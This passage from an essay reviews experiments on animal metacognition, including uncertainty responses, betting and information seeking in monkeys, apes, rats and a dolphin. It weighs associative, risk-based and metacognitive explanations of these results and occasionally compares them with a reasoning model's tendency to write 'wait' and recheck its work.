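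Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, argue that this effort is misguided. They imagine a quiz show that offers $1,000 for naming the 2008 European football champions, Manchester United or Chelsea. A wrong answer costs nothing, and "don't know" earns nothing. Even someone who knows they have no idea should guess. Subjects need a reason to decline, so rewarding them for it doesn't spoil an experiment. The important question is what information they use to decide. Similarly, reinforcement learning may have made a reasoning model recheck more often, but the rechecks could still depend on either a signal inside the model or the wording of the problem.

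The three researchers also have a model of their own, which Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, in *Metacognition in animals* (2009), call the behavioural economic model. It assumes only that perception is noisy and that the animal picks the response with the highest expected payoff. In Foote and Crystal's experiment, a rat that classified a noise correctly as short or long earned 6 pellets. If *x* is the rat's impression of the length, the expected payoff for answering "short" is

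Q(*x*) = P(short | *x*) × value of 6 pellets

The probability comes from Bayes' theorem. Declining is worth the value of 3 pellets, whatever the impression.

If 3 pellets are worth half as much as 6, declining never gives the model a higher expected reward, because the better answer is always at least 50% likely to be right. The researchers therefore added risk aversion by setting the value of *A* pellets at *A* to the power of *c*. The best fit to the rats' choices was *c* = 0.46, which makes 3 pellets worth about 73% as much as 6, so the model declines whenever its chance of being right is below 73%. Risk aversion also explains why the rats declined at all, although declining earned them hardly any extra food.

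Jozefowiez and colleagues set the amount of the model's noise from the forced trials and the value of *c* from how often the rats declined, so the model's accuracy on chosen trials was a prediction. The model met both criteria and, by the usual standard, did better than the rats, because it predicted an advantage for chosen trials at every length of the sound, while the rats showed one only for the hardest.

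The model was initially less successful at reproducing results from memory tests. Jozefowiez and colleagues assumed that noise in memory grows with the delay, but as the delay increased, their first version declined more often and then less often, unlike Hampton's monkeys. At long delays, the impressions were so spread out that fewer fell in the middle region, where declining was the better choice. The researchers solved this by letting the model learn separate payoffs for each delay.

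The monkeys had only 100 trials with the full range of delays, which may be too few to learn this. Jozefowiez and colleagues respond that the monkeys had practised extensively with two delays and could have extrapolated. They also note that one of Hampton's two monkeys declined more often after long delays but was no more accurate on chosen trials, so it was probably going by the delay alone. The assumption is plausible, but they added it after the simpler version of the model had failed, so the match with the memory results supports the model less than the match with the rat results does.

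### Feedback out of order

An animal that learns from reward has to connect each outcome to what it did. In 2006, Smith and another team made this difficult for two monkeys that were classifying boxes of pixels as sparse or dense. After each block of four trials, the monkeys got all the food they had earned, followed by all their timeouts. They received nothing before then, so they couldn't tell which outcome belonged to which trial.

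One of the monkeys still used the uncertainty response adaptively, but not in the way its success rate would predict. It declined equally often at two densities, although it was right 95% of the time at one and only 24% at the other. Both densities were about equally far from the point at which the monkey switched from mostly answering "sparse" to mostly answering "dense", which was some way from the correct boundary. Smith and colleagues concluded that the monkey was following its own decisions rather than the rewards.

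Couchman, Coutinho, Beran and Smith went further in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010) by moving monkeys to different kinds of task, for instance from judging density to judging line length or ellipse shape. Payoffs learned for particular densities would not help with the new tasks. People did the tasks too, and both species still declined the most difficult trials, even though they received only a summary of their results after each block. The researchers suggested that the monkeys were monitoring their decisions, though not necessarily with full self-awareness.

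Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement learner can reproduce this result. The model stores a strength for each combination of stimulus and response and updates it from rewards and penalties. Such a model can still learn when feedback comes late, but more slowly. If a learner divided the total for a block equally among its four responses, then with the payoffs in the earlier example, answers to the easy stimulus would still get more credit on average than answers to the hard one, but the difference would be 0.175 instead of 0.7.

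A learner can also generalise from easy trials. Whenever the monkey in the 2006 experiment moved to a new range, it briefly received immediate feedback on the sparsest and densest boxes. It could have applied what it learned to similar boxes, but less strongly towards the middle of the range. Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest that even a low tendency to decline would then be stronger than the weak tendencies to give either answer. Such an animal would decline most where those two tendencies were equally strong, even if it made more errors elsewhere. The monkey's behaviour roughly fits this pattern.

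Le Pelley's simulation means that the result of Couchman and colleagues doesn't rule out reinforcement learning, though the simulation doesn't establish that the monkeys learned this way. Smith replies that Le Pelley's definition of association excludes nothing. If any learned link between an internal state and a response is associative, then so is a person's "I'm not sure", and no experiment could count against the associative account. Smith and colleagues had already warned in 2009 against calling everything a stimulus. They imagined an animal that reported doubts about whether a proof of God's existence was circular, and said nobody would call this a response to a stimulus.

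The reply is a good reason not to treat the word "associative" as an explanation. Le Pelley's model could still be right about how the monkeys learned, because it specifies what they store and how they update it. But a close fit to their choices is not enough to show that the model is right. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) demonstrated this with data from a macaque that had classified boxes at 60 densities over about 3,000 trials.

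The researchers compared the flat-line model with one in which the animal sets two confidence limits and declines whenever its impression falls between them. Each model had two adjustable numbers. The flat-line model's predictions differed from the observed proportions by an average of 0.019, and the confidence model's by 0.014. When the researchers then fitted the confidence model to the flat-line model's predictions, the average difference was only 0.0013. The predictions are so close because in both models the animal declines when its impression falls within a middle band. Raising the flat line widens this band, as does moving the confidence limits apart.

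If two models predict the same choices, those choices can't show which model is right. Appealing to simplicity doesn't settle the matter here either. Jozefowiez and colleagues use Occam's razor to argue for the account without metacognition. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church think it is simpler to give the same explanation for monkeys and people, since monkeys and people produce nearly identical results in some of these tasks. But Jozefowiez and colleagues could also give the same explanation for both, because they suspect that people may not need metacognition for these tasks either.

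### Risk, anxiety and knowing that one is unsure

The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects both interpretations. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he agrees with Smith that association doesn't explain the results with primates. But he distinguishes the deliberate control of thinking from metarepresentation, which means representing one's own mental states, and he doubts that the animals do the latter. In his view, they respond to risk or anxiety. A monkey faced with a borderline box feels anxious about what might happen if it gives either answer, so it chooses the option that feels safer.

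Carruthers's account can explain why monkeys decline appropriately in new tasks, because anxiety, unlike an aversion to particular tones or densities, could arise in any task. But anxiety would help the monkey only if it increased when an error was likely. The account therefore requires something inside the animal that varies with the likelihood of error, and this could be a private signal. Carruthers denies, however, that the monkey represents it as a fact about its own mind.

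The psychologist Josef Perner makes a related distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. People can be irritable all morning before they notice it. A monkey can be uncertain, in the sense that it is equally inclined toward two answers, and can waver or skip the trial as a result, without knowing that it is uncertain. The animal in the flat-line model is uncertain in this way.

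Subias and colleagues list Carruthers and Perner among those who associate metacognition with representing one's own knowledge and beliefs, which researchers call declarative metacognition. Others accept procedural metacognition, in which an animal monitors and controls its thinking without representing what it knows or believes. Proust (2019) considers the objections to procedural metacognition in animals and compares procedural metacognition with a later version of Carruthers's account, in which animals engage in "basic questioning".

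Some evidence from people supports the distinction between acting on uncertainty and judging it. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* describes two experiments in which people did a betting task like the ones used with monkeys and also explicitly judged their own performance. How well they did on the betting task was unrelated to how well they judged their performance. An earlier study found the same with a task in which people could skip trials. The researchers take this as evidence that the monkey tasks don't measure metacognition. That conclusion is rather strong, because the tasks differed in other ways that could have hidden a relationship, but the results do fit the idea that the two abilities are separate.

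Brain studies suggest that confidence may involve its own computation. *Knowing Ourselves Together* cites experiments in which inactivating parts of the prefrontal cortex in rodents and monkeys changed how well the animals' confidence matched their accuracy, independently of how accurate they were. The paper adds that such a computation might still be automatic, and that an animal could learn it from reward.

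## Which cue explanations have experiments ruled out?

Researchers test whether an animal relies on a cue by removing it or making it misleading, then checking whether the animal still skips, bets or looks at the right times. No single experiment does this for every cue, so none rules out every explanation. The evidence for monitoring in animals therefore comes from a series of controls, most of them on rhesus monkeys.

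### Seven explanations for looking again

The most systematic of these studies began with the tests with tubes. Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, created a computer version. A monkey could take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. The researchers considered seven reasons why it might ask to see the answer:

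| Hypothesis | Why the monkey asks |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cue association | It has learned that its own hesitation or wavering goes with errors |
| Rote response learning | It has learned to ask in certain recognisable situations |
| Expectancy violation | Something unusual about the trial surprised it |
| Response competition | No answer attracts it strongly, so it does something else |
| Generalized search | It looks around until it finds the answer, whatever it remembers |
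| Postural mediation | It has no posture, such as leaning towards the right place, to guide its choice |
| Memory monitoring | Its memory of the answer is weak |

Basile and colleagues found no support for the first six hypotheses and repeated support for memory monitoring. The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether the researchers had weakened it or it had varied naturally from trial to trial. The natural variation is especially informative because rote learning and surprise both depend on something that marks out certain trials, and a monkey making a generalized search would ask just as often when it remembered the answer well.

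Hesitation and response competition are harder to separate from weak memory, because a monkey that has forgotten the answer may also waver and not strongly favor any answer. Other experiments have therefore tested those two explanations differently.

The result also doesn't settle what counts as monitoring a memory. Basile and colleagues conclude that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a cue for seeking information. Crystal and Foote could accept this conclusion and still deny that the monkeys are showing metacognition, because using such a cue requires no secondary representation.

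### Moving to a new task

An animal that has learned to avoid particular stimuli has to learn again when the stimuli change. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, four monkeys that already used an uncertainty response in one task began using it in two others without further training. One required them to learn which of two choices was correct, and the other to match mirror images. They couldn't have been relying on which stimuli to avoid in the earlier task. But they already knew the other two tasks, so they may have learned from those tasks which trials they tended to get wrong.

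Brown, Templer and Hampton (2017), in *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys*, tested transfer in six experiments. The monkeys first learned a perceptual task in which they could decline a trial for a small guaranteed reward, and they declined hard trials more often. The researchers then gave them new perceptual tests. The monkeys showed only a trend towards transfer in the second and third experiments, but showed reliable transfer in the fourth.

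The last two experiments used memory tests. The thesis *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* points out that a monkey cannot use the display of such a test to decide whether to decline, because the difficulty depends on what the monkey remembers. In the final experiment, the monkeys chose whether to take the test before it appeared, and how often they declined still varied with its difficulty.

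These results count against the idea that monkeys only learn to avoid certain pictures, but they are less conclusive about what the monkeys use instead. Some monkeys transferred from perception to memory better than others, and Brown and colleagues call their evidence for a general private signal provisional. The monkeys that failed to transfer may have been using public cues all along.

### "Uncertain" and "middle"

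In many perceptual tasks, the hard trials all lie in the middle of the stimulus range. An animal might therefore treat the uncertainty response as a third category, for stimuli that are neither high nor low. *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes this objection.

Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009) tested this with six capuchins that classified boxes of pixels as sparse or dense. In one task, the monkeys could use an uncertainty response to decline the difficult boxes near the middle of the range. In the other, they earned a reward for classifying those same boxes as "middle". If declining were just a way of reporting "middle", monkeys that learned one response should have been able to learn the other.

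The capuchins used the "middle" response but hardly ever declined. The tasks also differed in pace and reward scheme, so the researchers made these more equal in a second experiment. Five of the six monkeys behaved as before, while the sixth also learned to decline appropriately. Recognising the middle of the range was evidently not enough to make a capuchin decline.

The flat-line model from the previous section can still explain this. In that model, declining has the same low strength for every stimulus, whereas a rewarded "middle" response would be strongest in the middle of the range. If the strength of declining is too low, the animal never declines, however well it recognises middling boxes. Payoffs do seem to matter to capuchins. Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, describe earlier experiments in which capuchins avoided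 declining until a guess was so unlikely to succeed that declining was much the better option.

The contrast between species is also an argument against purely associative explanations. Hampton (2019) notes that capuchins are much less likely than rhesus monkeys to behave metacognitively in the same situations. If these tasks required only associative learning, it would be odd for capuchins to fail them after learning "middle" so readily. Subias and colleagues report the usual reply, that species may differ in cognitive style or that a method may suit some species better than others. For example, a species more willing to gamble would decline trials less often even if it monitored itself equally well.

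### Response time

An animal could use its own slowness to respond as a cue in any task, so transfer to a new task doesn't rule that cue out. In *Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task*, Middlebrooks and Sommer (2011) trained two rhesus monkeys to report a decision with an eye movement and then bet on it. The bets depended on whether the decision was right, and neither visual cues nor reaction times could explain them. Middlebrooks and Sommer concluded that the monkeys relied on an internal trace of the decision. Reaction time is the only behavioural cue this rules out, and only in this task. The experiment also doesn't show what the trace contains, and the monkeys could have applied a learned rule to it instead of assessing themselves.

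*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) tested the response-time explanation in a harder memory task. Six monkeys saw five pictures one after another, drawn from a set of 6,000. Two then reappeared, and the monkey had to touch the one it had seen earlier. The monkeys made more mistakes and declined more tests when the two pictures had been closer together in the list. They were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on forced ones.

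On average, the monkeys took 1.57 seconds to decline a test and 1.37 seconds to accept one, but these times did not vary reliably with how far apart the pictures had been. Templer and colleagues argue that response time therefore can't explain why the monkeys declined more tests when the pictures had been close together. They think the extra 0.2 seconds could itself result from monitoring, because establishing that a memory is missing takes longer than finding one that is there.

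The task also made response competition a less likely explanation. The monkey could see the two pictures while deciding whether to take the test, but touching them had no effect until it accepted, so it couldn't answer first and skip the decision. A subtler kind of competition remains possible, because a monkey with a strong tendency to choose one of the pictures might have been quicker to accept the test that let it do so.

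The experiment also shows how hard it can be to classify a cue as public or private. Anyone who had watched the list could work out how far apart the two pictures had been, so the difficulty of the test was public. But that information was no longer on the screen when the monkey made its decision, so the monkey could use it only by remembering the list.

### Effort and better food

When looking into the tubes took more effort, Call's apes stopped looking if they had seen the food being hidden but still looked if they had not. This counts against the generalized search explanation, because apes that simply looked until they found food should have looked as much as before, or cut back equally in both cases.

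*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* describes a similar test on free-living monkeys. Of nine macaques that looked mainly when they needed to, five looked less when looking took more effort and they already knew where the food was, and the drop was statistically significant in three. All five kept looking often when they didn't know where it was. The researchers caution that there may have been too few trials to detect the effect in the others.

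Subias and colleagues take this flexibility as evidence against learned cues too, but that doesn't quite follow. Suppose food is hidden in one of three tubes. An ape that didn't see it hidden has a one in three chance of guessing right, so looking first raises its chance of getting the food by 67 percentage points. An ape that did see, and remembers correctly 95% of the time, gains only 5 points. If a gain of 2 points is enough to make bending down worthwhile, both apes should look. If it takes a gain of 10 points, only the ape that didn't see the food hidden should look.

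An animal that had learned those gains could reproduce Call's result by using a public cue, namely whether a screen had blocked its view. The effort control is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed habit of looking than against a habit that adjusts to the effort required. Apes get little practice in these tests, so they are less likely to have learned such details during the experiment, but they may have learned something similar earlier in life.

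Changing the quality of the food tests response competition. If an ape goes straight to a tube because the food attracts it, better food should attract it more strongly and make it look less. Call's apes looked more when the food was better, although Subias and colleagues caution that the pleasure of looking at good food could hide the effect of competition.

Neither control rules out an explanation from Carruthers and Williams. They suggest that ignorance makes an animal curious, and that curiosity makes it look. The animal doesn't need to be aware of its own ignorance. It would look mainly when it didn't know where the food was, and it might put up with extra effort to find out.

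### A second task in memory

If uncertainty responses were just well-learned associations, they shouldn't need much attention. Smith, Coutinho, Church and Beran (2013) tested this in *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus monkeys* by having macaques judge pixel density while holding something else in memory. The extra load disrupted the monkeys' uncertainty responses more than their perceptual ones.

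That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an animal declines by default, when no other response is strong enough. Such a response should hold up well under distraction. The result suggests that declining depends on working memory, the small store in which people and animals keep what they are currently using.

But a process can need working memory without being about the animal's own mind. Multiplying 17 by 24 in one's head, for example, takes working memory but no self-assessment. Carruthers could say that the monkeys were weighing the risks of each response and that the second task interfered with this. The monkeys may also have found the uncertainty response harder to learn, in which case the second task could have disrupted that response first, whatever it was based on.

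### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

A memory load can interfere with many processes at once. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) targeted a single region, sending a magnetic pulse to area 46d of the prefrontal cortex in two macaques (*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*). The monkeys judged the resolution of images, and after each answer they had to keep a hand on the screen for an unpredictable time to qualify for a reward. The researchers treated a willingness to wait longer as a sign of greater confidence.

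When the pulse was a sham, the monkeys waited longer after correct answers than after wrong ones. A real pulse 100 milliseconds after the images appeared eliminated that difference, but did not change the monkeys' accuracy, speed or average wait. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the answer did not remove the difference. The region therefore seems to matter while the monkey is making its judgement rather than while it is waiting.

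This counts against the view that confidence is just another output of the process that produces the answer. If it were, disrupting one should have disrupted the other. Subias and colleagues describe monkeys with an impaired prefrontal cortex as knowing something but behaving as if they didn't, and see this as support for procedural metacognition. However, the pulse could have blocked a simpler process that passes the strength of the answer to the decision to wait. The sample of two monkeys is also small, although both showed the same pattern.

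Without the disruption, the monkeys waited longer on easier trials than on harder ones when they were right, but less long when they were wrong. A monkey that waited longer for easy images would have done so in both cases, so a visible cue to difficulty is not enough to explain the pattern. The learner described in the previous section, which has noisy impressions of the stimuli, could still produce it. This learner gets an easy stimulus wrong only if its impression falls on the wrong side of the boundary. The impression is then usually close to the boundary, where the learner expects little reward, so it waits less.

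Cai and colleagues also checked whether the monkeys used their own speed to judge their answers. In a separate comparison of perception and memory with four monkeys, waiting time was unrelated to response time. The monkeys lost little by ignoring speed, since slower answers were only slightly more likely to be wrong (response time and accuracy correlated at about −0.08 in the perceptual task and −0.18 in the memory task). After the pulse to area 46d, the monkeys did wait less when they had answered slowly (a correlation of −0.195). Cai and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on speed once they had lost better information.

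Comparing the two tasks, Cai and colleagues also found that the monkeys' metacognition was highly specific to perception or memory. This fits the patchy transfer in the experiments by Brown and colleagues better than it fits a single signal of doubt that works across all tasks.

### When the cue is misleading

*A metacognitive illusion in monkeys* (Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon, 2017) describes an experiment in which a cue unrelated to accuracy changed how monkeys bet on their answers. The monkeys saw a line drawing, then had to pick it out of four drawings and bet on their answer, either before or after choosing. At first all the drawings were dark grey, and the monkeys bet high more often when they were right. The researchers then made half of the drawings black and half pale grey on a white background. The monkeys bet high more often on the black drawings, although they remembered them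 no better than the pale ones.

People make the same kind of mistake. In a study by Rhodes and Castel, people expected to remember words in large print better than words in small print, but recalled both equally well. *Knowing Ourselves Together* cites an experiment on eyewitness memory in which brighter photographs made people less accurate at recognising faces but more confident in their answers.

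The illusion seems at first to support the sceptics, because contrast is a public cue that anyone looking at the drawing can see. Ferrigno and colleagues also found that the monkeys bet higher on complex drawings and on drawings unlike the rest of the set, and lower when the alternatives resembled the sample. These effects remained when the researchers controlled for response time and counted only correct answers. Someone who saw only the pictures could therefore predict some of a monkey's bets.

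Ferrigno and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They say an animal that learned by association should have avoided following contrast, because doing so made the monkeys' bets less accurate and lost them rewards. That conclusion is too strong, because an associative learner can generalise wrongly. Complex and unusual drawings were easier for the monkeys to remember. An animal that had learned to bet high on pictures that stand out might do the same with black lines. It might also take a long time to unlearn this when the effect on its bets was small, as it was here. The illusion does rule out the idea that the monkeys learned to follow contrast because doing so earned rewards in this task.

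Relying on a cue doesn't exclude metacognition, because any standard that disqualified monkeys for it would also disqualify people. Psychologists have two main accounts of how people judge their own memory. On the direct access account, people examine the memory itself. On the inferential account, they estimate how good it is from cues such as how easily an answer comes to mind, how familiar something seems or how clearly they saw it. Illusions, such as expecting to remember something better because it is in large print, are evidence that people infer at least some of the time. If a person who does this is still judging their own memory, a monkey that bets high on black drawings may be doing so too.

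Dark lines could lead a monkey to bet high by making the high-risk icon attractive directly or by raising the monkey's estimate of its own success. The bets would look the same either way, so an effect of contrast on betting neither rules out metacognition nor shows it. When every drawing was dark grey, the monkeys' bets still followed accuracy, so contrast can't have been their only source of information. But the drawings still differed in complexity and in how much they stood out, and the monkeys could have used those cues. Similarly, if a reasoning model rechecks more on long problems, that is evidence against a private signal only if its rechecks no longer follow errors among problems of the same length.

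The illusion may also be hard to reproduce. Beran and Friedlein looked for a similar effect with large and small images. Thirteen capuchins and five rhesus monkeys passed the training. In each trial, the monkey saw a picture for one second and, after a ten-second delay, had to find it among four. The monkey placed its bet at the beginning or the end of the delay. A high bet earned four pellets if the answer was correct and a 30-second timeout if it was wrong, while a low bet earned two pellets or a 10-second timeout.

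Most of the monkeys settled on one bet. In the last phase, 12 of the 15 remaining monkeys bet high at least 90% of the time, and two others nearly always bet low. They did this even though they got 76% of trials right with clip art and only 28% with sets of similar red shapes, where guessing would give 25%. They were no more accurate when they could choose their bet than when they couldn't, and in the first phase they had been slightly less accurate.

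Beran and Friedlein think that betting while remembering a picture may have overloaded the monkeys, which would fit the finding that a memory load disrupts uncertainty responses. The payoffs may also have given the monkeys little reason to monitor carefully. At any level of accuracy, a low bet earned half as much food per trial as a high one, and its only advantage was a shorter timeout. If a trial takes about 15 seconds without the timeout, and 30% of trials use the red shapes, a monkey that bet low on those shapes and high on the rest would earn only about 11% more food per minute than one that always bet high. But this small benefit can't explain why two monkeys nearly always bet low, and Beran and Friedlein point out that monkeys usually learn well from timeouts this long in other tasks.

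### What researchers still dispute

Most researchers now think that simple association can't explain everything macaques do in these experiments, and Subias and colleagues describe this as a consensus. Beran and Friedlein say more cautiously that some performances must be explained by executive functioning and cognitive control, if not full metacognition. Ferrigno and colleagues accept that associative explanations are still possible, partly because models like Le Pelley's can learn even from delayed feedback.

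Researchers agree much less about what should replace simple association. The monkeys might respond directly to the strength of a memory, as Basile and colleagues' results suggest, or infer their chance of success from a mixture of cues, as people often do. They might also be weighing risks without representing their own minds, as Carruthers proposes. These accounts overlap, since a strong memory could be one of the cues and a low chance of success could make a choice feel risky.

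Subias and colleagues recommend testing the same animals with several methods, each designed to test a different rival explanation, and comparing the results with the predictions of computational models. They also suggest making animals switch between tasks within a session, which would leave little time to learn a separate rule for each task. An animal might still use a different strategy for each task, so passing all of them would not prove that it relies on a single signal.

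## When is an animal's hesitation a sign of uncertainty?

A model that writes "wait" interrupts its work. This is more like a monkey moving its cursor back and forth before it answers than like one declining a trial or placing a bet. Psychologists have described this kind of hesitation in animals since the 1920s, but they have studied it much less than declining and betting.

Researchers need separate evidence to show that an animal hesitates more when the task is difficult, that it uses the hesitation as a cue for what to do next, and that hesitating leads to a better choice. An animal could waver on every hard trial without noticing that it does so or choosing any better as a result.

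### Slowing and wavering on hard trials

Natua, the dolphin in the 1995 experiment, swam towards the paddles so fast on easy trials that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics, as Smith and colleagues recall. On other trials he swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes how observers rated these movements without knowing the pitch of the tone, so their expectations about a trial's difficulty couldn't influence the ratings. The ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers could combine them into a single hesitation score. Plotted against pitch, the score followed the same curve as Natua's use of the third paddle.

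Smith and colleagues argue that Natua wouldn't have behaved so distinctively if he had simply learned a third reaction to a third class of tones. This is a fair argument against a learned aversion to certain pitches, but response competition predicts the same wavering, because tones near 2,100 Hz drew him about equally to both paddles. The hesitation score also varied with pitch, a public cue. To find out whether it varied with error as well, researchers would have to compare his hesitation on right and wrong answers to the same tone.

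Matthias Allritz, Emma McEwen and Josep Call counted hesitations more precisely in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*. Three chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo had learned to touch five pictures on a screen in a fixed order. In the test, 30 of every 100 trials showed only two of the five, and the chimpanzee had to touch the earlier one first. This is called a transitive-inference task because the order of two pictures can be inferred from their places relative to a third. Primates generally find it harder when the two pictures are close together in the list or when both come late. The chimpanzees heard the chime for a correct touch whichever picture they chose, so they couldn't learn from these trials which pairs they tended to get wrong.

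McEwen went through the videos and counted each time a chimpanzee's hand changed direction or hovered over a picture before the first touch. A second observer coded 270 of the 690 trials, and the two sets of counts correlated at 0.72. The chimpanzees wavered at least once on 227 trials, or 33%. The table shows how the expected number of wavering movements changed with difficulty, calculated from the coefficients in the researchers' statistical models:

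| Chimpanzee | Average per trial | Earlier picture one place later in the list | Pictures one place further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 0.54 | +72% | −37% |
| Jahaga | 0.35 | +95% | −61% |
| Kofi | 0.45 | +177% | −61% |

The two effects overlap, because pictures that both come late in a five-item list are also close together. Each extreme had only one pair. Still, all three animals wavered more on harder pairs by both measures.

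The chimpanzees made few mistakes, however. At every level of difficulty, Alex and Kofi chose correctly at least 92% of the time and Jahaga at least 79%. Even if they wavered before every mistake, well over half of the trials with wavering must have ended in a correct choice. Wavering could still be a sign of uncertainty, since a person can be unsure and right. But with so few errors, the study is evidence that chimpanzees waver more when a choice is harder, and provides little evidence on whether they waver more before mistakes.

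The chimpanzees wavered clearly more on some pairs than on others, even among pairs they nearly always got right. Wavering therefore revealed differences in difficulty that their scores barely showed. A reasoning model's use of "wait" might similarly reveal differences in difficulty among problems it usually solves.

Allritz and colleagues also criticise an earlier study of great apes, in which the animals with middling success hesitated most. Averages for each animal can't explain why an animal hesitates on one trial and not the next. Comparing different models' accuracy with how often they write "wait" would have the same weakness.

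### Rats at a choice point

The psychologist Edward Tolman watched rats choose between two doors, a black one that led to a reward and a white one that led to an empty room. According to *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism*, the rats turned their heads from one door to the other, more at the start of learning than once their performance had settled. Researchers call this behaviour vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try out each option without taking it. Tolman thought such "lookings and runnings back and forth" might give behaviourists a definition of consciousness.

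The looking depends on more than how long the rat has been learning. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reviews studies in which animals also did it when two outcomes were close in value, when the rewards changed or when the evidence conflicted. The looking disappeared when a simple routine was enough, such as always turning left at a certain cue. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people in a virtual environment also paused longer and turned back and forth more when an offer was close to the limit of what they would accept, and when they went against their own preferences by refusing a good offer or accepting a poor one.

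In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, Hasz and Redish (2018) gave rats two choices in each trial. As a rat repeated the same choice, it looked back and forth less at the first choice point. (The abstract originally reported an increase, which Hasz and Redish corrected.) Repetition made no difference at the second choice point, where the rats looked back and forth more only if the first choice had led somewhere unexpected. A rat in a routine could therefore still hesitate when something unusual happened.

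In rats, practice removed the hesitation, and surprise brought it back. On the habit account of a model's rechecks, more practice should instead make "wait" more common at the places where training has established it. But practice may affect rats and models differently, because a model's rechecks are part of the text that training rewards, whereas a rat doesn't earn more food by continuing to look.

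Brain recordings suggest that rats may be considering where each path leads when they pause. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a certain spot. Adam Johnson and David Redish found that at choice points, place cells for the paths ahead could fire while the rat stood still. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, note that these "forward sweeps" appear early in learning and vanish soon afterwards. A rat could consider the paths without assessing how likely it was to be wrong, just as someone can compare two routes on a map without judging how well they read maps.

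### Movements that look purposeful

Repeated behaviour can also develop without any difficult choice. In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), the behaviourist B. F. Skinner described eight hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals whatever they did. Six developed distinct routines. One turned anticlockwise around the cage between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side.

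Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. Whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food arrived became more likely, so the bird was more likely to be doing it when food arrived again. The process needs no connection between the movement and the food beyond coincidence in time. (Reward for a correct answer might similarly strengthen words in a model's reasoning that did nothing to produce it.)

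John Staddon, who later helped develop the behavioural economic model of the uncertainty response, repeated the experiment with Virginia Simmelhag. In *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), they recorded what pigeons did at each moment between feedings. Early in the interval, when food was unlikely, the birds turned, paced and did other things. Late in the interval, when food was due, they came to peck. Accidental reinforcement can't easily explain the early activities, because they hardly ever coincided with food. It can't easily explain the pecking either, because some birds at first had their heads in the feeder opening when the food came, yet pecking replaced that behaviour. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the timing of the food and the pigeons' natural repertoire explained much of the birds' behaviour.

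The reinterpretation makes habits harder to recognise, because it means a routine can be non-random without being a response to doubt. The pigeons reliably turned at one stage of the interval. If an experimenter had always presented hard trials at that stage, the pigeons would have turned more often on hard trials, and the turning might have looked like hesitation.

Time can also mislead because animals usually take longer on hard trials, which gives any movement that occurs at a steady rate more chances to appear. In the Leipzig chimpanzees, the number of wavering movements correlated with response time at between 0.61 and 0.71. Part of that must be because wavering takes time, but the correlations alone don't show which caused which. Similarly, a model's longer answers have more room for the word "wait", so the count per answer could rise with difficulty even if the rate per step stayed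 the same.

### Hesitation as a cue for the next choice

Some of the best evidence about what happens after a hesitation comes from a rhesus monkey called Murph. In *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey*, Sayers, Evans and colleagues (2015) recorded his behaviour as he classified boxes of pixels as sparse or dense, or escaped the trial. On trials he escaped, he was slow to begin, slow to respond and wavered a lot with the joystick. The wavering remained high after the researchers controlled for trial difficulty, so difficulty can't fully explain it. Some other factor, which varied between equally difficult trials, was associated with both wavering and escaping.

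Murph may have escaped because he noticed that he was wavering, or response competition could have produced both the wavering and the escapes, because weak tendencies to answer would leave the cursor without a clear direction. Natua's wavering also often preceded his use of the third paddle, and the same two explanations are possible. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to change the wavering without changing the difficulty, for instance by making the joystick stiffer, and see whether the monkey escaped less often.

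Sayers and colleagues also saw Murph let food pellets pile up and eat them during or after trials of every kind, including those he got wrong. They take this as evidence that food alone didn't drive his choices. I don't think it is strong evidence, because a pellet dropping into the tray could reward a monkey even if he ate it later.

Experiments with people come closer to showing that hesitation itself serves as a cue. Across 76 datasets, people who took longer to answer reported lower confidence, with an average correlation of −0.24. Allritz and colleagues describe two experiments on the role of movement. In one, the link between slow responses and a feeling of having nearly made a mistake was stronger when muscles in the wrong hand had begun to tense. In the other, people judged colours, and their confidence matched their accuracy better when they rated it after learning which button stood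 for which colour. Knowing the button let them feel which way they were about to respond. They may also have had slightly longer to think, so the second result is less direct evidence than the first.

Monkeys don't always use this cue. The monkeys Cai and colleagues tested made little use of their own response speed unless a magnetic pulse had disrupted their prefrontal cortex.

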